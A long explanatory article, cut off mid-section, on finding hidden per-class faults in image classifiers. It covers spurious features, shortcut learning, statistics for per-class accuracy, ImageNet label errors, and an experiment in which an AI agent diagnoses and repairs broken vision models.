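# Inspecting Image Classifiers One Class at a Time to Find Hidden Faults

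## How a classifier can be right on average and wrong about one class

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set by training on labelled examples. Researchers often study them on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes such as "hummingbird", "fireboat" and "freight car". They usually measure a network's accuracy, the share of held-back test photographs that it labels correctly. Because accuracy is a single figure for all classes, it can stay high while the network does badly on one class. It can also stay high while the network gets a class right using evidence that will not hold elsewhere, such as recognising hummingbirds by the bird feeder. Inspecting one class at a time is a way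 to find such faults.

### From picture to class score

Each layer of a network combines the numbers from the layer before it into new ones. Numbers in early layers mostly respond to textures and simple shapes, while those in late layers respond to more recognisable things, such as a dog's head or a bicycle wheel. The numbers in the last hidden layer are the features. A ResNet-50, a widely studied design, has 2,048 of them.

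One more layer turns the features into scores, one for each class. Write φⱼ(x) for the value of feature j on image x. The class score of class k, also known as its logit, is then

sₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · φⱼ(x) + bₖ

To score class k, the network multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. The weights wₖ₁, wₖ₂ and so on are the class weights of class k, and every class has its own row of them. The network predicts the class with the highest score. (Networks usually convert the scores into probabilities afterwards, which doesn't change their order.) Because the score is a sum, anyone with access to the network can see how much each feature contributed to it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) built their search for faults on this property in *Spurious Features Everywhere*.

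A network can label a picture "hummingbird" when no bird is present, because the class score is a sum and one large term can be enough. In an invented example, one feature responds to the body and beak of a hummingbird and has a class weight of 1.5, another responds to bird feeders and has a class weight of 1.2, and the constant is −0.5. A photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder gives the two features the values 2 and 3, so the score for "hummingbird" is 3.0 + 3.6 − 0.5 = 6.1. Without the bird, the first feature falls to 0 and the score is 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1. If no other class scores more than 3.1 on that picture, the network labels the empty feeder "hummingbird".

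### One class in a thousand

Per-class accuracy is the share of test images of one class that the network labels correctly. When all classes have the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies, so with 1,000 classes, a change in one class's accuracy changes overall accuracy by only a thousandth as much. If accuracy on one class falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so this drop would add 30 errors among 50,000 images, a change few developers would investigate.

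Large gaps in accuracy between classes occur even when training gives every class equal weight. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly labels every test image in its best class but only 16% of those in its worst.

Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on individual classes falls. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) examined random cropping, a routine training step that cuts a random piece out of each picture and enlarges it. Strong cropping improves average accuracy but can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20%. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47%. Some of this loss is only apparent. When Kirichenko and colleagues scored the same predictions against labels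 that accept any plausible answer, the loss on "barn spider" disappeared, and the average loss over the 50 worst-hit classes shrank from 5% to 1%. The remaining loss often came from the training images of a related class. A tight crop from a photograph of a car may show little except a wheel but still carry the label "car", so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. The resulting errors appear under "wheel".

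Low per-class accuracy is therefore only a reason to look closer. High per-class accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because it measures only whether the labels were right, not what the network based them on.

### Core, correlated and spurious features

In this field, "feature" can mean either a number in the last hidden layer, as above, or a visible thing in the picture that such a number responds to. The terms that follow concern visible things.

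A core feature is part of the class object, like the beak of a hummingbird. A correlated feature, like a bird feeder, often appears with the object but also occurs without it. This correlation exists in the images regardless of any network. The feature becomes spurious when a network uses it as evidence for the class, so the same feeder may be spurious for one network and merely correlated for another. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, use a slightly different definition, in which a spurious feature is anything that tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid".

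A spurious feature is not always harmful. People also use an object's surroundings to become more certain of what it is. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class prediction by itself, with no object of that class in the image, and they describe two patterns.

They call one of these faults spurious class extension, in which a network assigns a class to images that do not contain its object. Their example is the hummingbird and the bird feeder, which they found by splitting the class score into components. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one. Networks trained on these images recognise hummingbirds, but they also label images of a feeder without a bird "hummingbird". They similarly label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

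The other pattern is the spurious shared feature, which appears in two classes but is more common in one of them. Jets of water occur in photographs of both fireboats and fountains. ImageNet has more of them under "fireboat", so a network learns to associate water jets with that class and mislabels many fountains. The two patterns can overlap. Some parts of a hummingbird feeder mimic flowers, and flowers also appear in pictures of bees. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder with no hummingbird present. Four different networks all label these photographs "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an available class.

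An ordinary test set can expose a shared feature. The test images include fountains with water jets, the network gets them wrong, and the errors lower the per-class accuracy of "fountain". They also show up in the confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true class, how often the network predicted each class. (An inspector who looks only at the accuracy of "fireboat" will miss them, because the water jet helps there.)

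Class extension leaves no such trace. To detect it, the test set would need pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes has no entry for bird feeders, so nobody collected such pictures, and nearly every test image with a feeder also shows a hummingbird. A classifier that relies on the feeder therefore still labels those images correctly. Relying on the feeder may even raise the measured accuracy, because it helps the classifier label photographs in which the bird is small or blurred.

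### Why training produces such faults

An image classifier is trained to label its training images correctly, and usually more than one rule will do that. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The simple network they trained used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ.

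Which rule a network uses depends largely on which is easier to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images with a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to give the answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. Networks may still represent the ignored half internally, however. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the strongest components of networks trained on this task respond to the photographs.

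Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used similar stacked pictures to test whether ease is what matters. The lower half, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the upper half was a spurious feature that matched it perfectly. They measured difficulty by the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles.

| Spurious upper half | Easier than the clothing? | Accuracy on ordinary validation images | Accuracy with the upper half blanked out |
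|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | Yes | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Photograph of an aeroplane or a car | No | 99.12% | 98.95% |

With two classes, 50.75% is guessing. Both networks look excellent on ordinary validation images, and one of them has learned nothing usable about clothes. (When Murali and colleagues speak of "harmful" spurious features they mean those that make the training task easier, which is a different test from the one Neuhaus and colleagues apply.)

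This happens partly because training adjusts weights in response to the remaining error. Once an easy feature accounts for most of the labels, little error is left for learning harder features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes this as simple features starving complex ones, and finds it even where the complex features predict the label better.

Starvation is seldom total, though, and the hummingbird case is milder, since those networks can recognise the bird. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial yes-or-no problems in which they could set the difficulty of both the core and the spurious feature. The easier the spurious feature was, the more slowly the networks learned the core one. With unlimited data the networks did learn the core feature, but they also kept the spurious one, and its weights in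 the final layer hardly changed. The researchers saw similar behaviour on image datasets. They also warn against assuming that networks always learn easy features first and hard ones afterwards, because in some of their problems the network learned both at the same time.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the cheapest description of the labels. A rule p has a fixed cost L(p), the bits needed to state the rule, and a running cost D(p), the average number of extra bits per image that its mistakes require. With N training images the total is

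L(p) + N · D(p)

A complex rule that makes fewer mistakes therefore overtakes a simple one only when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to state and saves 0.01 bits per image, the switch comes at 100,000 images. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched from colour to shape roughly as the formula predicts. But with enough data, networks also began to use complicated watermarks that they had not learned from smaller datasets.

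The formula suggests that more photographs of the same kind will not fix the bird feeder problem. If every training photograph of a feeder also shows a hummingbird, the rule "hummingbird or feeder" makes no more mistakes on the training set than the rule "hummingbird", so D is the same for both and no value of N gives the stricter rule an advantage. Pictures of feeders under another label would help. ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, has a class for bird feeders, and Neuhaus and colleagues found that networks first trained on it depended less on spurious features overall, though still substantially.

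Developers tend to overlook these faults because they usually split one collection at random into training, validation and test images. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the same coincidences then recur in all three parts, so accuracy stays high through model selection and final evaluation.

Many researchers call a network of this kind a "Clever Hans", after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary movements of its questioners, and that it failed when it could not see them or when they did not know the answer. One such image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

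### Why a fault can stay within one class

A classifier can be right on average and wrong about one class partly because the score formula gives each class its own row of weights. A misplaced weight on the feeder feature in the "hummingbird" row changes only the "hummingbird" score. It lowers accuracy on other classes only when that inflated score exceeds theirs.

Class-selective neurons, which respond to only a few classes, are common in the late layers of a network, and the final decision depends on them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) switched off neurons in a ResNet-50. Losing class-selective neurons did more damage than losing random ones in the last part of the network, but less in the early and middle parts.

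Overall accuracy barely changes when a classifier gets much worse at one class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on "youth hostel" dropped by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied another network for the same 365 classes. They ranked the 512 units of a late layer by their importance for telling ski resorts from other places, a yes-or-no test on which guessing scores 50%. The top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered the score on this test from 81.4% to 53.5%, but lowered accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to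 52.6%. When they kept those 20 and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) applies the same idea to connections, looking for class circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough to reproduce a network's behaviour on one class.

The classes are only partly separate. The 1,000 classes share a layer of 2,048 features, so many features affect several classes. The bed unit, for example, mattered for both youth hostels and bedrooms. A fault in one class may well appear in weaker form in the most similar classes.

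## Measuring each class and ruling out noise, wrong labels and broken pipelines

An inspection by class starts with a table of how well the network does on each class. Some low figures come from faults in the network, and others come from chance, wrong labels in the test set, or mistakes in the surrounding software. An inspector who doesn't rule out these other causes first may spend days trying to explain a fault the network doesn't have.

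### The first table

The inspector runs the network on labelled test images, counts the results in a confusion matrix, and works out two figures for each class. One is per-class accuracy. The other is precision, the share of the network's predictions of a class that are right. In an invented example with 50 test images per class, the part of the matrix for fireboats and fountains looks like this:

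| True class | Predicted "fireboat" | Predicted "fountain" | Predicted something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireboat | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Fountain | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| All other classes | 2 | 6 | (the rest) |

The rows give per-class accuracy, which is 96% for "fireboat" and 72% for "fountain". The columns give precision, which is 80% for "fireboat" because the network predicted it 60 times and was right 48 times. This suggests that something other than a fireboat can trigger the label, probably fountains, since 10 of the 12 wrong predictions were for images labeled "fountain".

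Unlike per-class accuracy, precision depends on how common each class is. If fountains are ten times as common as fireboats where the network is used, it will label about 100 fountains "fireboat" for every 48 fireboats it gets right, and precision falls to about 32%.

The matrix for all of ImageNet has a million cells and only 50,000 validation images to fill them, so it is impractical to read cell by cell. Kirichenko and colleagues use the confusion rate from class k to class l, which is the share of class k's test images that the network labels l. Sorting these rates from highest to lowest puts the most confused pairs first. Neither the rates nor the two figures show why an error occurred, and a network that recognises hummingbirds by the feeder can do well on all of them.

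### How far chance alone spreads the classes

A measured accuracy varies with the images that happen to be in the test set. If a network's true accuracy on a class is p and the test set has n images of it, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the standard error is 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 1,000 classes. If it were tested on 50 images per class, about one class would score 60% or lower and about one would score 96% or higher. The ranking from worst to best would look meaningful, but the differences would be due entirely to chance.

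Each accuracy in the table should therefore have an interval next to it. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for proportions. If p̂ is the measured accuracy, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 correct out of 50 the interval runs from 67% to 89%. For 50 out of 50 it runs from 93% to 100%, whereas the simpler rule of adding and subtracting two standard errors would give a width of zero. The formula assumes independent images, so ten photographs of the same bird at the same feeder should not count as ten.

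Another common method is the bootstrap, which recomputes the accuracy on many random resamples of the test images. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), Wilson intervals contained the true accuracy more reliably than bootstrap intervals at every sample size, but the difference was small with about 50 images or more. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, uses Wilson intervals and lets the user exclude groups below a minimum size.

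An interval for one class doesn't account for the inspector having picked that class out of a thousand. The unlucky class above, with 30 correct out of 50, has an interval from 46% to 72%, which excludes its true accuracy of 80%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the accepted rate of false alarms by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 classes at 5%, the inspector flags a class only if its p-value is at most 0.00005. If the inspector tests only whether a class's accuracy is below 80%, the class must now score 54% or lower to be flagged. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the same correction to medical classifiers, comparing each subgroup of cases with the remaining cases.

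This correction also misses real faults. A class with a true accuracy of 70% would score 54% or lower only about once in 80 tests. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

For a first screening, accepting a few false alarms usually makes more sense. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged classes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × 0.05/1,000, and flags every class up to that rank. If 20 classes score 60% or lower, the procedure flags them all, although chance alone would produce about one such score.

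### Comparing two models on the same images

A class may also score low only because its images are hard to classify. Comparing the network with another one, or with an earlier version of itself, on the same images partly controls for this.

McNemar's test, the standard test for this, uses only the images on which exactly one of the two networks is right. Let b be the number that only the old network gets right, and c the number that only the new one gets right. If the networks were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to count towards b or c, like a coin toss. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) calculates the exact coin-toss probability when b + c is below 25. For larger counts it uses the statistic

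χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and looks up its probability in the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose the old network gets 40 of a class's 50 images right and the new one gets 35, with b = 8 and c = 3. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.23, so chance alone could easily produce this ten-point drop. Even in the clearest case, where the new network misses five images that the old one got right and corrects none of the old one's mistakes, the p-value is 0.06, so a ten-point drop on 50 images can never reach the usual 5% threshold in this test.

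This does not show that the two networks are equally good. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers of gastrointestinal images, separately tests for equivalence by checking whether the data rule out a difference of more than three percentage points in either direction. In the example above, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 points, so 50 images are too few to tell whether the difference exceeds that margin.

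The table below gives the approximate number of images needed to detect a true drop from 80% to 70%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 classes.

| Comparison | One class, chosen in advance | Any of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| One network against a fixed standard of 80% | 140 | 400 |
| Two networks on different images (per network) | 290 | 890 |
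| Two networks on the same images, with b + c equal to 20% of them | 155 | 475 |

Testing both networks on the same images roughly halves the number of images needed here. In general, it reduces the number by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' successes. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked this on 40 pairs of language models and found that the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer test items.

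ImageNet has 50 images per class, fewer than any figure in the table. The remedy that takes the least work is to use the full table only for screening, then collect a few hundred fresh images for each of the handful of classes that look suspicious. The smaller numbers in the middle column nearly apply to these images because the inspector chose the classes before seeing them.

### Variation between training runs

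Two networks with the same design and the same training data still differ, because training involves random choices such as the order of the images. The effect on overall accuracy is small. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites an experiment by Picard (2021) in which the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with 50 different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1%.

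Accuracy on single classes varies much more. Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Comparison*, trained ten ResNet-50 networks on each of several collections of similar-looking classes, always starting from the same pretrained weights. The standard deviation of a class's accuracy over the ten runs, averaged over the classes, was 4.0 points for 200 bird species and 2.6 points for 196 car models. In a collection of 555 North American bird categories, one network was 35% more accurate than another on some classes.

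Much of this variation may be luck with particular test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained many identical networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and split the test images into two halves. After long training, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02% better than average on the other. That result concerns overall accuracy, and luck can affect the accuracy of a single class with 50 test images even more.

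This matters most when judging a change in training. If one network trained the old way and one trained the new way differ by eight points on "wok", the difference may have nothing to do with the new method, so an inspector needs several runs of each. A weakness that recurs across runs and variants is more likely to come from the data or the class itself.

*Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports seven variants of a network with overall accuracies on CIFAR-10 between 90.95% and 91.36%. All seven did worst on cats, with accuracies from 74.5% to 80.2%, and mostly confused them with dogs. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error for cats is about 1.3 points, and chance can't explain the gap between cat accuracy and overall accuracy. *GF-Score* (2026) measured resistance to small malicious changes in the image and also found that cats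 were the worst class in 13 of 17 models.

### Changes that help on average and hurt single classes

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) measured how many classes lose accuracy when a network is trained with random cropping. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet five times with random cropping and five times without, and compared all 25 pairs. Cropping raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, but on average 12.3% of the classes did worse with it, and accuracy on some fell consistently by as much as 22%. They looked for a pattern in the affected classes and found none.

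The figure of 12.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose cropping helped every class by the same 6.6 points and changed the outcome on a fifth of the images. With 50 images per class, about 11% of the classes would still score lower by chance. Repeating the training doesn't remove this effect, because every run is tested on the same 50 images per class. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the largest losses. Under the same assumptions, it would almost never produce a fall of 22 points, or 11 images out of 50, even among 1,000 classes.

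Wrong and incomplete labels account for another part of the losses. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each class's accuracy under the strongest cropping with its best accuracy at any cropping strength. By the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points. By labels that accept any plausible answer, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11. (Taking the best of several settings inflates both counts a little, since the best result is partly luck.)

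The losses that remained often came from the training images of a related class, as in the earlier example of cars and wheels. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun tried switching off cropping for the classes it hurt. Kirichenko and colleagues found in their comparison that this lowered average accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes from 53.9% to 43.0%. They instead looked for classes that the network had begun to predict too often. To help "wheel", for example, they would crop the pictures of cars more gently.

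For each class and cropping strength, they counted false positives (images of other classes that the network assigned to that class) and false negatives (images of that class that it labelled as something else). They then chose the 50 classes whose false positives had grown most and gave each the cropping strength with the fewest total errors. Accuracy on the worst-hit classes rose to 56.3%, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 76.7%. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because they used the same validation images to choose the settings and to score them. The result still shows why the table needs precision as well as accuracy, since the classes to change were the ones with false positives.

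Changes to the test images also affect some classes more than others. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, on several altered versions of ImageNet. Changing the scale of the pictures lowered accuracy on every class by about 25% or more. The other changes had almost no effect on accuracy for some classes but lowered it sharply for others.

### Finding confused classes without labels

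A confusion matrix requires labelled images, which a buyer of a finished classifier may not have. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, proposed a method called DeepInspect that works with unlabelled ones. It groups the images by the label the network predicts. For each group it records how often each neuron is active, meaning that its output is above 0.5. Every class then has a list of activation probabilities, one per neuron, and the distance between classes a and b is

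Δ(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (P(Nᵢ | a) − P(Nᵢ | b))² )

where P(Nᵢ | a) is the share of images predicted as a for which neuron i is active. A small distance means that the network processes the two classes in nearly the same way and may confuse them. DeepInspect flags every pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the mean.

A related score looks for unequal treatment of two classes in the presence of a third:

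bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b))

In one network trained on photographs of activities, "baby" was much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often labelled a man with a baby as a woman.

Tian and colleagues checked the flagged pairs against actual errors on labelled test images. They also tried a simpler method that compares the two classes' rows of final-layer weights and uses no images.

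| Pairs inspected | Method | Share that were truly confused | Share of all confused pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), all flagged | DeepInspect | 26% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, closest 1% | DeepInspect | 80% | 14% |
| CIFAR-100, closest 1% | Class weights | 45% | 8% |
| ImageNet, all flagged | DeepInspect | 5% | 62% |
| ImageNet, closest 1% | DeepInspect | 21% | 17% |
| ImageNet, closest 1% | Class weights | 32% | 25% |

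On ImageNet, the method flagged nearly 74,000 pairs, of which about 4,000 were truly confused. Simply comparing class weights did better among the closest 1% of pairs. Tian and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, distances between activation lists reflect confusion less accurately. The confusion matrix is a more direct check, but when there is no labelled test set to build one, comparing class weights takes almost no computation and gives a reasonable first list.

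### Labels that overlap or are wrong

ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook computer". A network that labels a picture of a laptop "notebook computer" is correct in the ordinary sense, but the prediction counts as an error in the table, and the pair will appear near the top of the list of confusions.

Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the class confusions behind the accuracy losses from cropping into four kinds. They based the sorting on how similar the class names are in meaning and how often people who relabelled the images gave both labels to the same picture.

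| Kind of confusion | Example | Images of the first class that also carry the second label | Share of confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically the same class | sunglass, sunglasses | 87% | 16% |
| Different objects that appear together | seashore, sandbar | 64% | 21% |
| Similar objects | frying pan, wok | 9% | 53% |
| Unrelated objects | bath towel, pillow | Practically none | 10% |

Only the confusions between practically identical classes are clearly harmless. An inspector can test for them by merging the two labels and recounting the errors. If the errors disappear and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the classes, the fault is in the list of classes. Networks still separate such pairs better than chance by picking up accidental differences in how the dataset's makers collected the pictures. Confusions between unrelated objects are the rarest and deserve the most attention.

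Many individual images are also mislabelled. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper" and traced to a wildlife biologist in Utah, shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake. Each class has 50 images, so an average of six per class are mislabelled, enough to change a class's accuracy by more than the chance variation calculated earlier.

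A third of the images contain objects from more than one class, though the estimate depends on how thoroughly people look. Earlier relabelling projects put the share between 11% and 22%, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found roughly 40% in a selection of 625 classes. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object to be labelled, but dropped that rule because some objects were a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. Their seven annotators were not experts in animal species and saw suggestions from AI models while they worked. Corrected labels are better evidence than the original ones, but they can still be wrong.

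Volkov and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet and found that the correction raised their overall accuracy by only 0.05 to 1.2 points. General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures gained 5 to 6 points. The ImageNet networks probably gained less because they had learned the dataset's labelling habits, including some of the wrong ones. When an image had one valid label and its original label was wrong, these four networks gave the valid label only about 36% of the time. Small overall gains can therefore hide large rises and falls in the accuracy of single classes.

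Accepting every valid label can also hide a real fault. Academic gowns and mortarboards often appear together, so a picture of both may carry both labels, and either answer counts as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a network trained on tight crops may also answer "academic gown" when it sees only a mortarboard. The inspector should keep both scores and look at the images on which they differ. Volkov and colleagues offer a stricter check. They cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object, so each has a single right answer. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 14 points for the four networks trained on ImageNet. Some of the drop may come from losing helpful surroundings, and some from the unfamiliar framing.

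Collecting extra images from test sets derived from ImageNet doesn't avoid the problem of wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different AI models gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. In six derived test sets, this happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as in ImageNet with the corrected labels.

### Faults outside the trained network

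A classifier can also fail because engineers made a mistake when moving it into a new system. The new software may deliver the colour channels in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue, or label each output with the name of the next class in the list. The program still runs and shows no error message. *ML-EXray* (2021) introduced such mistakes one at a time into image classifiers for mobile devices. Scaling the pixel values to the wrong range lowered accuracy by up to 20%, and rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered it by 21% to 39%.

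Some of these faults should leave a recognisable pattern in the confusion matrix. If all outputs have shifted by one, accuracy is close to zero for nearly every class, and each class's images land in the neighbouring column. ImageNet lists many similar animals next to each other, so this can look like ordinary confusion between dog breeds, but the errors always go in the same direction. If a converter has swapped two classes, accuracy drops to almost zero for both, images of each are classified as the other, and the remaining classes are normal. Swapped colour channels leave no such regular pattern. They probably reduce accuracy most in classes that the network recognises by colour, so they are easy to mistake for faults in those classes.

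*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent can find and undo such faults without being told what they are. In each of 183 runs, an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received a vision model's weights, a small pool of images, and a tool for running the model up to 50 times. It had to decide whether anything was wrong, name the cause, and correct it by editing the weights. Except in the first round, the agent didn't know whether a fault existed.

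Every fault had a known exact or nearly exact remedy, so the researchers could measure how much of the lost score an edit restored:

recovery = (score after the edit − score with the fault) / (score without the fault − score with the fault)

They counted a recovery of at least 0.8 as a repair. They scored the classifiers by overall accuracy, so the experiment does not test the patterns across classes described above. The experiment also covered segmentation models, which label every pixel, and detection models, which draw boxes around objects.

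| Task | Faulty models repaired | Faults missed | Fault-free models edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told that a fault exists | 41 of 42 | 1 | None included |
| Classification, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Classification, with and without reference data | 12 of 24 | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Segmentation, four rounds | 49 of 57 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Detection | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |

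As a control, the researchers chose a library of simple repair scripts before the agents ran. One script tries every order of the colour channels, and another tries every shift of the class outputs. On faults that the library covered, the agents did no better than the scripts. After the main rounds, the researchers used what the agents had found to write a stronger script. It repaired 30 of 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, compared with 33 for the agents.

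The agents did better than the script on faults that nobody had prepared for. With five new types, one of which swapped three pairs of classes, the agents repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. Li and colleagues note that this comparison is one-sided, since they chose new faults that the script didn't cover. Retraining was a poor substitute for diagnosis, because fine-tuning all the weights on the labelled pool lowered the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by between 1.9 and 13 points.

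The agents' failures followed a pattern too. A ResNet-50 stores the average and the variance that its features had during training, layer by layer. An agent can measure the variance again on new images and calculate, for each layer,

d = median over channels of | log(measured variance / stored variance) |

The fault lies in the first layer where d jumps. Vision transformers, a newer design that treats an image as a sequence of patches, store no comparable figures. All nine missed faults in classification occurred on a vision transformer without reference data. When given reference data, the agents missed none of 12 faults and repaired 8, compared with 4 missed and 4 repaired without it.

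Chance variation made those faults hard to see any other way. In the round where the agents didn't know whether a fault existed, the four faults they missed lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 2.6 points, and the standard error on the pool of 500 labelled images was about two points. Agents also tended to stop after repairing one fault, and so overlooked a second, smaller one. They sometimes found the layer with shuffled channels but could not restore the order.

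The experiment used artificial faults with clean remedies, one agent model, and three instances of each condition. It also left out the simplest check, which is to run the original and current versions of the model on a few images and compare their outputs and weights. Li and colleagues advise doing this if the original is still available, because it locates most conversion errors directly. Without the original, they recommend a script for the known kinds of fault and an agent when the cause is unknown. They warn against relying on an agent's "no fault found" when the model stores no reference figures and the loss is within the noise of the test images.

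## Splitting a class into subgroups to find where its errors gather

Per-class accuracy is an average. A network that scores 90% on a class may spread its errors across all kinds of images or make nearly all of them on one kind. The second case is much more useful to an inspector, because what those images share or lack may show what the network relies on.

### How a class at 90% hides a subgroup at 40%

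An error slice is a subgroup of images that share a describable property and on which the network errs far more often than on the rest of the class. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write this as

e(class y, with attribute) ≫ e(class y, without attribute)

where e is the error rate. How large the gap must be is a matter of choice. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, required 10 percentage points in their experiments.

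In an invented example, a class has 500 test images, of which 50 were taken at night:

| Images | Number | Correct | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at night | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Taken by day | 450 | 430 | 20 | 95.6% |
| Whole class | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The error rate is 60% at night and 4.4% by day. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, add a second figure, error coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in the subgroup. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. They rank subgroups by the product of the two figures, 0.36 for the night images and about 0.02 for the rest, so that a subgroup of one misclassified picture doesn't come out on top. (With ImageNet's 50 images per class, the night group would have five images, too few for a reliable rate.)

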